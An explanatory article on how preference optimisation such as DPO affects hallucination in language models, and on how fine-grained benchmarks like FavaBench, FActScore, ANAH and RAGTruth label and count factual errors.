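# Preference optimisation against hallucination in language models, and how fine-grained benchmarks test it

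## What hallucination is and how preference optimisation works

A large language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It draws each token from a probability distribution over all the candidates, and nothing in that procedure checks whether the finished sentence is true. In the literature on these models, a hallucination is a claim in the output that is false or that the relevant evidence does not support. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, an open-source model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, the model gave three different dates, all wrong.

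Preference optimisation is a family of training methods that might reduce hallucination. The training data are preference pairs, each containing two answers to the same prompt, one marked "chosen" and the other "rejected". Training raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one. If the chosen answers contain fewer false claims, the model should come to make fewer of them. It is less clear that this happens in practice, or that an improvement on one kind of question extends to long answers on a specialised subject such as medicine.

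### Factuality and faithfulness

A model's output is factual if it agrees with the world, and faithful if it agrees with a source text supplied with the request. The wrong birthdays are failures of factuality. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) gives an example of a faithfulness failure, in which an article states that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019, but a summary of the article claims that the agency rejected it.

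A summary that repeats a mistake in its source is faithful but not factual. If it instead adds a true detail from elsewhere, it is factual but not faithful. So a dataset that labels summaries against their source documents does not directly measure whether a biography that a model writes without a source document is correct. Terminology also varies. Many papers call hallucinations "intrinsic" if they contradict the prompt and "extrinsic" if they contradict the training data or the outside world. These terms overlap with faithfulness and factuality but do not match them exactly.

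### Where the false claims come from

Developers train a chat model in stages. Pretraining fits a base model to a huge body of text by raising the probability it assigns to each next token, and the model learns most of its facts at this stage. Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining would produce falsehoods even if every sentence in the training text were true. Their proof uses the model as a classifier that counts a plausible statement as valid if the model assigns it a probability above a threshold. They show that the rate at which the model generates errors is at least twice its error rate as a classifier, up to small correction terms.

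Some facts, such as a stranger's birthday, follow no pattern that a classifier could learn. For these facts, the lower bound on a base model's error rate becomes the share of them that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, a base model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

The bound applies to calibrated models, roughly those whose probabilities match how often things turn out to be true, but not to models that abstain by declining to answer or saying they do not know. A model that abstained on every question would make no false claims, though it would be useless. Later training can therefore reduce hallucination somewhat without teaching the model new facts.

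After pretraining, a language model usually goes through supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains it to imitate example answers written by people or other models. Many developers then apply reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) describes the standard recipe. The SFT model generates pairs of answers, and human labellers mark which answer in each pair they prefer. A second network, the reward model, learns to score answers in line with those choices. Reinforcement learning then trains the language model to produce high-scoring answers, with a penalty for drifting away from the SFT model.

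The effect of RLHF on hallucination is still debated (*Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, 2026). Kalai and colleagues cite work in which RLHF and related methods reduced conspiracy theories and common misconceptions, but in *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* (2026), training on ordinary preference data raised the hallucination rate of several models.

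### The Bradley-Terry model and the DPO loss

To learn from pairs one needs a rule that connects scores to choices. The usual rule is the Bradley-Terry model of paired comparisons:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the chosen answer (w for "winner") and $y_l$ the rejected one. The function $r$ gives each answer a score, called its reward, and $\succ$ means "is preferred to". The logistic function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. The probability here depends only on the difference between the two rewards. It is one half when they are equal and approaches 1 as the chosen answer's lead grows.

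Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on preference pairs with a single loss and no separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues start from the RLHF objective, high reward minus a penalty for drift, and use the fact that its best solution has a known form. The ideal model takes the starting model's probability for each answer and multiplies it by $\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$, then rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. Reading that equation backwards gives the reward in terms of the two models:

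$$r(x, y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The rescaling term $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible answer, so nobody can compute it cheaply. But it depends on the prompt alone, and it cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other in the Bradley-Terry formula. What remains is the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}} \big[ \log \sigma\big( \beta\,(\Delta_w - \Delta_l) \big) \big]$$

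The model in training assigns probability $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ to answer $y$ after prompt $x$, where $\theta$ is the set of parameters that training adjusts. $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, a frozen copy of the starting model against which DPO measures change. $\Delta_w$ is the logarithm of the ratio $\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) / \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)$, which is how far the chosen answer's log-probability has risen above its value in the reference model. $\Delta_l$ is the same quantity for the rejected answer, and the difference $\Delta_w - \Delta_l$ is the margin. $\mathcal{D}$ is the dataset of preference pairs, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over it. $\beta$ sets how strongly the method resists drift from the reference model. All logarithms are natural. An answer's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so some later variants can mask out parts of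 an answer and train on the rest.

Suppose the prompt asks when the FDA approved the first Ebola vaccine, the chosen answer gives 2019 and the rejected answer gives another year. At the start of training, the model is identical to the reference model, so $\Delta_w$ and $\Delta_l$ are both zero, the preference probability is 0.5 and the loss is 0.693. Suppose that after some training with $\beta = 0.1$, the chosen answer's log-probability is 2 higher than under the reference model and the rejected answer's is 1 lower. The chosen answer is then about 7.4 times as probable as under the reference model, and the rejected one a little over a third as probable. The margin is 2 − (−1) = 3, so the preference probability is $\sigma(0.1 \times 3) \approx 0.574$ and the loss is −log 0.574 ≈ 0.554.

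Because $\beta$ is low, this large change in the model produces only a small change in the loss. With $\beta = 0.5$, the same margin would give a probability of about 0.818 and a loss of about 0.201. $\beta$ also controls when training eases off. The gradient for each pair includes a weight equal to one minus the preference probability. In the example, this weight has dropped only from 0.5 to 0.426, so training keeps widening the margin between the two answers.

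The loss depends only on the margin. If the chosen answer's log-probability fell by 1 and the rejected answer's fell by 4, the margin would again be 3 and the loss again 0.554. Such falls do occur in training, and researchers call the effect squeezing or likelihood displacement. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) traces it to the part of the update that pushes rejected answers down. This is a problem for factuality because when the correct year and one wrong year both lose probability, some other answer gains it, and the loss does not ensure that this answer is true.

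### What imitation may teach

SFT trains only on example answers and raises their probability, so other answers become less likely only because probabilities must sum to one. DPO trains the model to make a preferred answer more likely and a specific rejected answer less likely. To reduce hallucination, the rejected answers can include false claims the model actually makes.

A second argument for pairs concerns what SFT examples contain. Nearly every example shows a confident, detailed reply. If the reply includes facts that the base model did not pick up in pretraining, then imitating it amounts to practice at stating things with no basis in what the model has stored. Several researchers had proposed by 2023 that this teaches models to hallucinate, and an early controlled test came from Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*

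The study first tested what PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized base model from Google, already knew. It used short factual questions built from Wikidata, such as "Who founded Science of Mind?". For each question, it used ten prompts with different worked examples and collected the model's single most likely answer plus 16 random samples from each prompt, giving 170 answers per question. Questions the model never got right, about 36% of the total, were classed as Unknown. The rest were Known, in three grades: HighlyKnown if the most likely answer was right under every prompt, MaybeKnown if it was right under only some, and WeaklyKnown if only the random samples were ever right.

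They then built training sets of equal size with different shares of Unknown questions, and measured accuracy on separate test questions. No test fact appeared in training, so the model could answer only from what it had already learned, and they used the fall in accuracy to measure hallucination.

The model learned Unknown examples much more slowly than Known ones. When the team stopped training at the best point, after 5 to 10 passes through the data, the Unknown examples had done almost no harm because the model had learned few of them. After 50 passes it had learned them all, and accuracy fell in proportion to their number. When the model was trained only on Unknown questions, its accuracy on HighlyKnown test questions fell from 95.6% at the early stop to 55.8%. Accuracy also fell on kinds of question that were not in the training data.

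Two further results from the same experiments are relevant to preference training. Among training sets made from a single grade, MaybeKnown questions gave the highest test accuracy (43.6%, against 40.5% for HighlyKnown), so training helps most on questions the model already gets right some of the time. And when the team replaced the answers to Unknown questions with "I don't know", the model answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right, with no loss of accuracy from longer training. An ordinary model trained on the same questions answered everything and got 43.0% right. The abstaining model gave correct answers to only about 36% of all questions, so its lower error rate came partly from giving fewer correct answers. *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (2024) reports a consistent result, that wrong answers on unfamiliar questions tended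 to mirror the responses in the unfamiliar training examples.

### How well the finding has held up

Gekhman and colleagues tested one model, on answers a few words long, but the effect has since appeared in other models. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) recreated the experiment with two sizes of Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1. In their main runs, accuracy on HighlyKnown questions outside the training set peaked at 93%, then fell by about 15 percentage points as the model learned unknown facts. Accuracy stayed level when the training set contained only known facts.

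Kaplan and colleagues give a different explanation, though. They fine-tuned models on invented places and the countries they supposedly lie in. Half the experiments used name-like inventions such as "Bergadena", and the other half used random identifiers. If training on unknown facts taught a general habit of answering without basis, both kinds should do equal harm. With a million invented facts, the name-like places lowered accuracy on real places by 39 points, and the random identifiers lowered it by between 0 and 4. Kaplan and colleagues conclude that new facts overwrite similar old facts. This is good evidence about forgetting but weaker evidence against a habit of guessing, because the model could already answer all the test questions before fine-tuning, and a greater readiness to guess would show mainly on questions it could not answer.

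Their remedy was a penalty that kept the model's output probabilities close to those of a frozen earlier copy. It cut the loss from 15 points to about 2, while the model still learned the new facts. They note that some preference methods constrain the model in a similar way. DPO's reference model might give some of the same protection, but DPO measures drift only on the answers in its pairs, so the same result isn't guaranteed.

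Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, controlled the model's knowledge more tightly by inventing people and teaching the model some of their details in advance. When they replaced every training fact about one attribute, such as university, with an unknown one, accuracy on that attribute fell by more than half. A small category made up entirely of unknown facts did more harm than the same number of unknown facts mixed with known ones. This could matter in specialised fields, where whole categories of fact may be new to the model, although the researchers did not fine-tune on medical text.

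Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) provide the evidence for long answers in *Stick to What You Know*. They split each training answer into atomic claims (short statements that can be checked individually), tested which claims the base model, Qwen 3 4B, could recall, and rewrote the answers to contain only known claims, only unknown ones, or equal numbers of both. They then had the models trained on these answers write 500 biographies and describe 500 entities from WildHalu, a benchmark in which about half the entities have no Wikipedia page.

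| Known claims in training answers | Biographies: claims supported | Biographies: refusals | WildHalu: claims supported | WildHalu: refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51.8% | 214 | 84.7% | 97 |
| 50% | 39.5% | 13 | 78.7% | 45 |
| 0% | 39.1% | 4 | 79.0% | 22 |

Training on known claims alone clearly gave the most reliable answers. Unlike in Gekhman and colleagues' results, reliability did not fall linearly with the share of unknown claims, since training on an even mix of known and unknown claims was about as bad as training on unknown claims alone. Much of the improvement from using only known claims came from the model attempting less. It refused far more often than the other versions, though all saw the same 302 refusals in training, and its biographies contained 2,679 supported claims in total, against 4,268 for the half-and-half version.

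### What preference training can be expected to change

These experiments suggest that a model's answer to a factual question depends on what it absorbed in pretraining and on which of its available answers it produces, and that preference pairs affect only the second. In *Self-Memory Alignment*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that Baichuan1, a Chinese model, answered about 48% of their factual questions correctly, but when they drew eight more varied answers to each question, at least one was correct far more often. They take this as a sign that the model has knowledge it fails to use. Eight attempts at a date will sometimes include the right one by luck, so the model probably has less unused knowledge than the gap implies. Still, when a model produces both right and wrong answers to a question, training on a pair made from them can make the right answer more likely.

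Preference pairs can also make a model answer more or less confidently, and more or less often, depending on the labels. Kalai and colleagues point out that if a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score zero, guessing is always the better policy. If a wrong answer loses nine points, a right one gains one and "I don't know" still scores zero, answering improves the expected score only when the model is more than 90% confident. Whoever decides whether a preference pair favours an abstention or a doubtful answer is setting a similar threshold, knowingly or not.

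Becker and colleagues compared public checkpoints of the 7B version of OLMo 3 Instruct, an open model, after SFT and after DPO. On biographies, the share of supported claims rose from 30.7% to 45.7%, and refusals rose from 9 to 200 out of 500. On WildHalu, the share of supported claims fell from 77.9% to 76.6%. The two stages differ in their data as well as their loss, so the comparison cannot show that DPO itself caused the change. But a higher share of supported claims about obscure people, along with many more refusals, is what one would expect if training had changed how readily the model answers and left its knowledge much the same.

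The hypothesis to test is that preference training mostly changes which of its possible answers a model gives, and how confidently, and seldom teaches it new facts. If so, gains should be largest on questions the model already sometimes answers correctly, and smallest in fields that pretraining covered thinly. On other questions, any drop in false claims should come with shorter answers or more abstention. The hypothesis fits less well when an expert or a stronger model writes the chosen answer. That answer may contain facts the model being trained never learned, and DPO then raises the probability of asserting them, much as SFT would. Gekhman and colleagues noted that their result might extend to DPO for this reason, and left the question for later work.

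## How fine-grained benchmarks label errors

To find out whether preference training has reduced false claims, researchers have to count them, and the count depends on the unit they label. Take an invented answer to a request for a short life of Marie Curie:

> Marie Curie was born in Warsaw. She won her first Nobel Prize in 1905 and later published a novel, *The Radium Lamp*.

The birthplace is right. The date is wrong, since the prize came in 1903, and the novel does not exist.

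An annotator who labels whole answers marks this one as hallucinated because it contains at least one false claim. An annotator who labels sentences marks only the second sentence as hallucinated. One who labels spans (stretches of text) marks "1905" as a wrong entity and the novel as an invention. Annotators can also split the answer into atomic claims: Curie was born in Warsaw, she won a Nobel Prize, her first came in 1905, and she published a novel called *The Radium Lamp*. Two of the four are true, so factual precision (the share of claims that the evidence supports) is 50%.

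Now suppose that training teaches the model the right date but leaves the novel in place.

| Unit | Original answer | With the right date |
|---|---|---|
| Whole answer | hallucinated | hallucinated |
| Sentence | 1 of 2 has an error | 1 of 2 has an error |
| Span with error type | 1 entity error, 1 invention | 1 invention |
| Atomic claim | 2 of 4 supported (50%) | 3 of 4 supported (75%) |

If a model cut its false claims from six per answer to two, the improvement would show up in span and claim labels but not in whole-answer labels.

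Finer labels also leave more to the annotator's judgement. An annotator who marks only "1905" and the title marks 4 of the 22 words (18%), while one who marks the date and everything from "later" to "Lamp" marks 8 (36%). Likewise, splitting the last claim in two (that she published a novel, and that it had this title) lowers factual precision to 40%. Scores from two datasets are therefore hard to compare, even for identical text.

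### FavaBench

Mishra, Asai and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-grained Hallucination Detection and Editing for Language Models*, built FavaBench to test whether a system can find and classify errors in free-standing answers. They count a statement as a hallucination if it is factually wrong or if outside knowledge does not support it. In practice, outside knowledge means the web pages that a search returns. They exclude errors of arithmetic, logic and common sense.

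There are six types. The paper illustrates them with the footballer Lionel Messi.

| Type | What is wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Entity | One name, date or place; replacing it makes the sentence true | Messi was born on 12 June 1987 (it was 24 June) |
| Relation | The verb, preposition or adjective that links two things | Messi acquired Paris Saint-Germain (the club acquired him) |
| Contradictory sentence | The whole statement; no small edit can save it | Messi was never captain of Argentina |
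| Invented | The statement concerns something that does not exist | Messi is known for his "airplane kick" |
| Subjective | The statement is an opinion | Messi is the best player in the world |
| Unverifiable | A search finds nothing for or against a factual statement | Messi likes singing to his family when free |

An annotator can fix an entity or relation error by changing a phrase, but has to delete errors of the other four types. The last two types cover opinions, which are not false, and unverifiable details, which may be true. A model could therefore lower its error count by dropping words of praise, without getting any more facts right.

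The benchmark has 200 prompts. Fifty are questions from the Open Assistant collection that GPT-4 classified as needing world knowledge, and 50 are open questions from the No Robots dataset. The researchers wrote another 50 intended to require more reasoning, and made the last 50 by fitting entries from WebNLG, a set of structured facts, into a template. They gave all 200 prompts to ChatGPT (the March 2023 version) and to the 7B and 70B versions of Llama 2 Chat, which produced 600 responses in total.

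Twenty students, half of them graduate students in language processing, annotated the responses after a 45-minute training session, with two annotators for each response. Annotators highlighted the faulty text, chose an error type from a menu and typed a correction for entity and relation errors. For an unverifiable statement, they had to list the ten web pages they had looked through. Annotating a response took about ten minutes and cost $3.50.

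A detector (a trained classifier that predicts whether a text contains a hallucination) takes these responses as input, and its score measures agreement with the annotators. Because two careful people may draw a span's boundaries differently, Mishra and colleagues score by sentence. For each type $t$, the question is whether a sentence contains an error of that type:

$$\text{Prec}^t = \frac{TP^t}{TP^t + FP^t}, \qquad \text{Rec}^t = \frac{TP^t}{TP^t + FN^t}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{1}{6}\sum_{t} \frac{2\,\text{Prec}^t\,\text{Rec}^t}{\text{Prec}^t + \text{Rec}^t}$$

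$TP^t$ counts the sentences that both the detector and the annotators mark with type $t$, $FP^t$ those that only the detector marks, and $FN^t$ those that only the annotators mark. (The numerator printed in the paper counts every sentence on which the two agree, including those that neither marks. That could push precision above 1, so the standard definition is presumably what the team meant.)

Suppose 40 sentences contain entity errors, and a detector flags 50 sentences and is right about 30. Its precision is 0.6, its recall is 0.75 and its F1 for that type is 0.67. Now suppose only four sentences contain relation errors, and the detector finds one of them with no false alarms. Its F1 for relations is 0.4, and finding one more would raise it to 0.67. That one sentence would raise the average F1 across the six types by more than four points on a 100-point scale. This problem affects FavaBench,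 where relation errors made up 4.7% of ChatGPT's errors and 2.8% of those of the larger Llama model.

### What annotator disagreement limits

The two annotators agreed 75.1% of the time on whether a sentence contained an error, and 60.3% of the time on its exact type. Mishra and colleagues say they calculated Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement expected by chance, but they report percentages, so it is unclear whether these figures include that correction. The correction could be large. If each annotator marked 30% of sentences at random, they would agree on 58% of sentences (0.3² + 0.7²). With that much agreement expected by chance, a raw agreement of 75.1% would give a kappa of about 0.41.

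This especially limits the study of detectors. A detector that disagrees with the labels on a quarter of the sentences may be no worse than a second human annotator. If it agrees with the labels more often than that, it's hard to tell whether it is better at detecting errors or has learned the habits of these particular students.

Random disagreement between annotators does less harm when a study compares a model before and after preference training. It mostly makes the difference harder to detect, and labelling more responses can make up for that, provided the annotators do not know which model wrote each response. Findings about error types are less reliable. Suppose a study reports that training removed invented facts but left unverifiable ones. An annotator has to establish that *The Radium Lamp* does not exist before labelling the book invented, and one who searches briefly and finds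 nothing may label it unverifiable. The apparent effect of training could then come from how long annotators searched. *HalluScope* (2026), a benchmark with 12 error types for models that process images as well as text, similarly reports that annotators typically agreed on whether a span was hallucinated but sometimes chose different types.

The published shares of each error type should also be treated with caution. In the main text of the FavaBench paper, entity errors make up 48.3% of all detected errors, but in an appendix table they make up 28.4%, and unverifiable statements are the largest group, at 40.3%.

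ChatGPT hallucinated at least once in 59.8% of its responses, Llama 2 7B in 70.2% and Llama 2 70B in 64.9%. These models date from 2023, and their rates can't be used to infer the error rates of later models.

### FActScore and factual precision

FActScore has no error types. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, asked models to "Tell me a bio of" a given person, split each biography into atomic claims and checked every claim against Wikipedia. For an answer $y$ with the set of claims $A_y$, and a knowledge source $C$,

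$$f(y) = \frac{1}{|A_y|} \sum_{a \in A_y} \mathbb{1}[a \text{ is supported by } C]$$

and a model's FActScore is the average of $f(y)$ over the prompts that it answers. Sentences were too coarse for the purpose: 40% of the sentences in ChatGPT's biographies mixed supported and unsupported claims.

The definition assumes that whether the source supports a claim is beyond debate, that every claim carries equal weight, and that the source does not contradict itself. *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version, restates these assumptions. Biographies checked against Wikipedia come reasonably close to meeting them. Min and colleagues warn against using the method where facts are nuanced or debatable, or where sources often conflict, as can happen with medical evidence. Equal weight also suits medicine poorly, because a wrong dose would lower a model's score no more than a wrong birthplace.

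Human annotators scored model-written biographies of 183 people. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3% and the search engine Perplexity 71.5%. On the tenth of the data that two people labelled, they agreed on 88% to 96% of claims, depending on the model. This agreement is well above FavaBench's, probably because the annotators only had to check each claim against one source, without classifying errors. ChatGPT's score fell from 80% for the people most often mentioned in pretraining text to 16% for the rarest, so the choice of people can affect scores more than the choice of model.

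A claim labelled "not supported" is not always false. The team examined 30 of Perplexity's claims with this label and attributed three to annotation error and one to a mistake or inconsistency in Wikipedia. Another seven got the label because Wikipedia did not mention something it should have mentioned if true, such as an actor's part in a film.

Checking one biography by hand cost $4, so Min and colleagues also built a claim checker, a system that splits an answer into atomic claims and checks each against evidence. One language model splits the answer, a search component fetches Wikipedia passages, and a second model, the judge, compares the probabilities of "True" and "False" as the next word after the claim. The best version of the checker for each tested model came within two points of the human score, but no version was best for all three models. One version's estimate was off by 0.4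 points for ChatGPT but by 9.9 for Perplexity, and a simpler version overestimated ChatGPT's score by 17 points.

The low average error also hides mistakes about individual claims. ChatGPT judged individual claims more accurately, but most of its mistakes were accepting unsupported ones, which inflated the total. A version built on the smaller LLaMA 7B made more mistakes, but it wrongly accepted some claims and wrongly rejected others, so the errors cancelled out. A checker whose errors cancel out can rank models well but still be a poor guide to which of two answers is better, as building a preference pair requires.

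FActScore also doesn't measure what an answer leaves out. A model that abstains on hard names, or gives only two safe facts about each person, can score higher than a more useful one. Min and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the abstention rate and the number of claims alongside the score. In Becker and colleagues' biographies, the version with the highest factual precision also refused most often.

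### ANAH and its trained annotator

*ANAH* (Ji, Gu and colleagues, 2024) labels individual sentences, about 12,000 of them from some 4,300 answers in English and Chinese. Each sentence gets one of four labels: no hallucination, contradictory, unverifiable, or no fact (for remarks such as "I hope my reply is helpful"). The annotation also includes the relevant fragment of a reference document and, where needed, a correction. For example, one answer about the Persian mathematician Omar Khayyam credits him with a "Treatise on the Circumference of a Circle". The reference lists a work on dividing a quadrant of a circle, so the sentence is labelled "contradictory" and the correction gives that work's title.

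GPT-4 drafted the annotations and people then corrected them. The draft label matched the final one for 87% of sentences overall, but for only 76% of the unverifiable ones. This agreement probably overstates GPT-4's accuracy, since people tend to leave a draft alone, as *ANAH-v2* (Gu, Ji and colleagues, 2024) acknowledges. The topics are also easier than average, because Ji and colleagues preferred those that occur often in books, and FActScore's results suggest that models do best on such topics.

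Ji and colleagues used their labels to test whether one hallucination makes later ones in the same answer more likely. In English answers, 58.5% of sentences with an earlier hallucination in the same answer were hallucinated, compared with 14.6% of those without one. They interpret this as hallucinations accumulating within an answer, but the make-up of the dataset could explain much of the gap. GPT-3.5 wrote some answers with access to the reference document, and about 9% of the English sentences in these were hallucinated. An early InternLM model wrote the others without the document, and 57% of its English sentences were hallucinated. If the calculation pools the two groups, as it seems to, an earlier hallucination mainly indicates that InternLM wrote the answer.

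ANAH-v2 extends the labelling to 822,520 sentences, most of which no person has checked. Gu and colleagues trained a 7B model, the annotator, on the original labels. It then labelled 13 more models' answers to the same questions, generating several candidate annotations per sentence and choosing the type by majority vote. They retrained the annotator on the enlarged data and repeated the process with new topics. The annotator's accuracy on held-out sentences from ANAH rose from 84.9% to 88.2% and then 89.6%, compared with 87.0% for GPT-4. Mask-DPO, a later sentence-level variant of DPO, draws on ANAH.

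Gu and colleagues also used the annotator to score new answers from 13 open models. Without a reference document, the models hallucinated in 47% to 88% of their sentences, depending on the model. With one, the range was 5% to 58%. The models ranked in broadly the same order whichever version of the annotator scored them.

### RAGTruth and labels against a supplied source

FavaBench and FActScore test factuality, while *RAGTruth* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tests faithfulness in retrieval-augmented generation, where a system fetches documents and a model writes from them. Six models received 2,965 inputs of three kinds: everyday questions with three retrieved passages each, news articles to summarise, and structured data about restaurants and nightlife venues to turn into a description. The models produced 17,790 responses, and annotators marked the words that the input did not support.

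Annotators label each error as either a conflict with the source or baseless information, and as either evident or subtle. In one example, the source passage gives 20 to 32 weeks of pregnancy as the best time for a 3D ultrasound scan, and 24 to 30 weeks as the best time for pictures. The model's response gives 20 to 32 weeks for the best pictures, which the annotator marked as an evident conflict. Baseless information was considerably more common than conflict.

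Two people labelled each response, and those on which they differed considerably got a third review. The two agreed on 91.8% of responses and 78.8% of spans, so the span labels were again less reliable than the response labels.

RAGTruth's labels record whether the source supports a statement, not whether it is true. If a model adds that a restaurant takes credit cards and the data do not mention it, annotators mark a hallucination even if the restaurant does take them. The dataset separately flags statements that may be true, so that users can exclude them. If users keep them, a model trained to reduce RAGTruth errors learns to stay close to its source.

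### HaluEval and errors written to order

Every dataset described so far collects mistakes that models made while trying to answer. For most of HaluEval, released in 2023, Li, Cheng and colleagues instead asked ChatGPT to write a plausible but false counterpart to a correct answer, and the label applies to the answer as a whole. The question-answering part, for instance, pairs correct answers from an earlier dataset, HotpotQA, with hallucinated ones. A smaller part contains ordinary ChatGPT responses that people labelled.

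Generating false answers with ChatGPT is a cheap way to get many examples, each paired with a true answer. But Niu and colleagues argue that artificial hallucinations can differ substantially from natural ones. The errors ChatGPT produces when prompted for convincing falsehoods may not be the ones another model tends to make.

Some indirect evidence supports them. Mishra and colleagues trained a detector, FAVA, on about 35,000 passages into which ChatGPT and GPT-4 had inserted errors of the six types. On FavaBench's natural responses from ChatGPT, FAVA reached an F1 of only 16.7 out of 100 for inventions. In *FRED*, Tan, Huang and Wu (2025) tested a different detector on the inserted errors and got 93.6 for the same type. The detectors differ, so this is not a controlled comparison, but the gap is very large. The results that Tan and colleagues report "on FAVA" are for synthetic passages,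 so they are not comparable with scores on FavaBench's human labels.

### Datasets from 2025 and 2026

More recent work has mainly widened the range of languages, tasks and fields. *When Models Lie, We Learn* (2025) introduces PsiloQA, a set of questions and answers in several languages with span labels. It also describes Mu-SHROOM, a shared task with hallucinated spans in 14 languages. *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs* (2025) presents FINAL, a set of 1,400 annotated examples for testing whether a language model can locate inconsistencies with a source. For finance, Tan and colleagues replaced FavaBench's invented and subjective types with numerical and temporal errors, then inserted errors of all six resulting types into answers about company reports. Their work shows that a taxonomy can be adapted to a specialised field, but it does not yet show that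 detectors find the errors models make there on their own.

*SHAM-Bench* (Huang and Lane, 2026) is the most useful of the new benchmarks for judging the others. It puts nine existing test sets, including FavaBench, RAGTruth and Mu-SHROOM, into one format with 6,461 examples, and compares seven detection methods on them. A detector trained on RAGTruth had a span-level F1 score (where 1 is perfect) of 0.835 on RAGTruth's summaries and 0.865 on its questions. On FavaBench it scored only 0.327, which was the best result of any method. Mishra and colleagues' own detector scored 0.235 there, and a prompted GPT-5-mini scored 0.260.

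It is hard to say how much the detectors are at fault. Huang and Lane gave them evidence that GPT-5 had retrieved, which may differ from the pages the original annotators read. They also didn't test any of the largest models as a prompted detector. The human labels are also in doubt. GPT-5-mini's marks overlapped with 75% of the human-marked spans across the whole benchmark. GPT-5.4 then classified the spans that GPT-5-mini had missed entirely, and attributed 64% of them to mistakes by the human annotators. Nobody checked this classification by hand, and Huang and Lane call it approximate.

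Span boundaries also add noise to the labels. According to *Enoki* (2026), annotators often mark a phrase that contains the error instead of the smallest wrong part. In its example, a Mu-SHROOM question about how far back collage goes, the contradiction lies in a few words but the label covers a much broader phrase. A detector that marks only those few words loses points because its span doesn't match the label.

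### Using a detector benchmark to test a generator

Most of these datasets contain fixed texts and fixed labels. They measure how well a detector finds errors in responses that other models wrote, often in 2023. A preference-tuned model generates responses, so it plays no part in that test. When researchers report evaluating such a model "on FavaBench", the reader first needs to find out which of three main procedures they used.

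**Scoring new answers.** The tuned model and its starting model answer the same prompts, and a claim checker or detector labels the results. Min and colleagues did this for 12 language models and Gu and colleagues for 13. The method looks at what the model writes, and it can cover thousands of answers at low cost. Its weakness is that the result mixes the model's errors with the detector's. Let $p$ be the true share of sentences with an error, $s$ the share of those that the detector catches, and $q$ the share of correct sentences that it wrongly flags. The measured rate is

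$$m = s\,p + q\,(1 - p)$$

With $s = 0.75$ and $q = 0.10$, a true fall in the error rate from 30% to 20% appears as a smaller fall, from 29.5% to 23%. The problem is worse if training changes the style of the answers, because a study can then report an improvement that did not happen. If the tuned model writes plainer sentences and the false-alarm rate $q$ drops to 0.05 as a result, the measured error rate falls from 29.5% to 26% even though the true rate is still 30%.

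Huang and Lane's results suggest that such shifts matter in practice. The detector trained on RAGTruth's summaries, which contain few hallucinated words, flagged too little on other summaries. The one trained on PsiloQA, where 96% of training examples contain a hallucination, flagged too much on question sets where hallucinations are rare. To correct for this, people can check a sample of answers from both models and estimate $s$ and $q$ for each. This check matters most when the same detector also chose the training pairs, because the model may have learned to write errors that the detector overlooks.

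**Comparing probabilities.** A benchmark that supplies corrections can be turned into pairs of texts that differ in one fact. Researchers then compute the probability that the model assigns to each version, without letting it write anything. For the Curie answer, they would check whether

$$\log \pi(\text{"…in 1903"} \mid x) - \log \pi(\text{"…in 1905"} \mid x)$$

is positive, and whether training has increased it. (This uses the tested model's own probabilities, whereas FActScore's "True" and "False" come from the judge.) No detector is needed, the result is exact, and it isolates a single fact. HaluEval's paired answers lend themselves to the same treatment, though they can also differ in length and style.

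But DPO trains on almost the same quantity, the probability of the correct text relative to the wrong text. If the test pairs resemble the training pairs, an increase shows little more than that the optimisation worked. It also doesn't show what the model would write. Suppose the model gives the correct year, 1903, a probability of 40% and the wrong year, 1905, a probability of 20% before training, and 10% and 2% afterwards. The correct year was twice as probable as the wrong one and is now five times as probable, but the model writes it only a quarter as often as before. Other continuations now have the remaining 88%. This fall in the probability of the correct answer is called likelihood displacement, and it can occur in DPO.

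The comparison also works only when a correction replaces a phrase with one of similar length. Each extra token lowers a text's total probability, so when a correction deletes an invented sentence, the shorter version usually has the higher probability for that reason alone. The comparison therefore can't be used for four of FavaBench's six error types.

**Fresh annotation.** The third option takes only the prompts from the benchmark. Both models answer them, and people label the new answers under the original guidelines without knowing which model wrote each one. This gives the most direct evidence about the tuned model, and is the only option of the three that doesn't depend on a machine's judgement or on old text.

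Labelling 200 answers from each of two models for FavaBench, with two annotators per answer, would require 800 annotations. At the original rates, this would cost about $2,800 and take about 133 hours, which is practical once but not after every training run.

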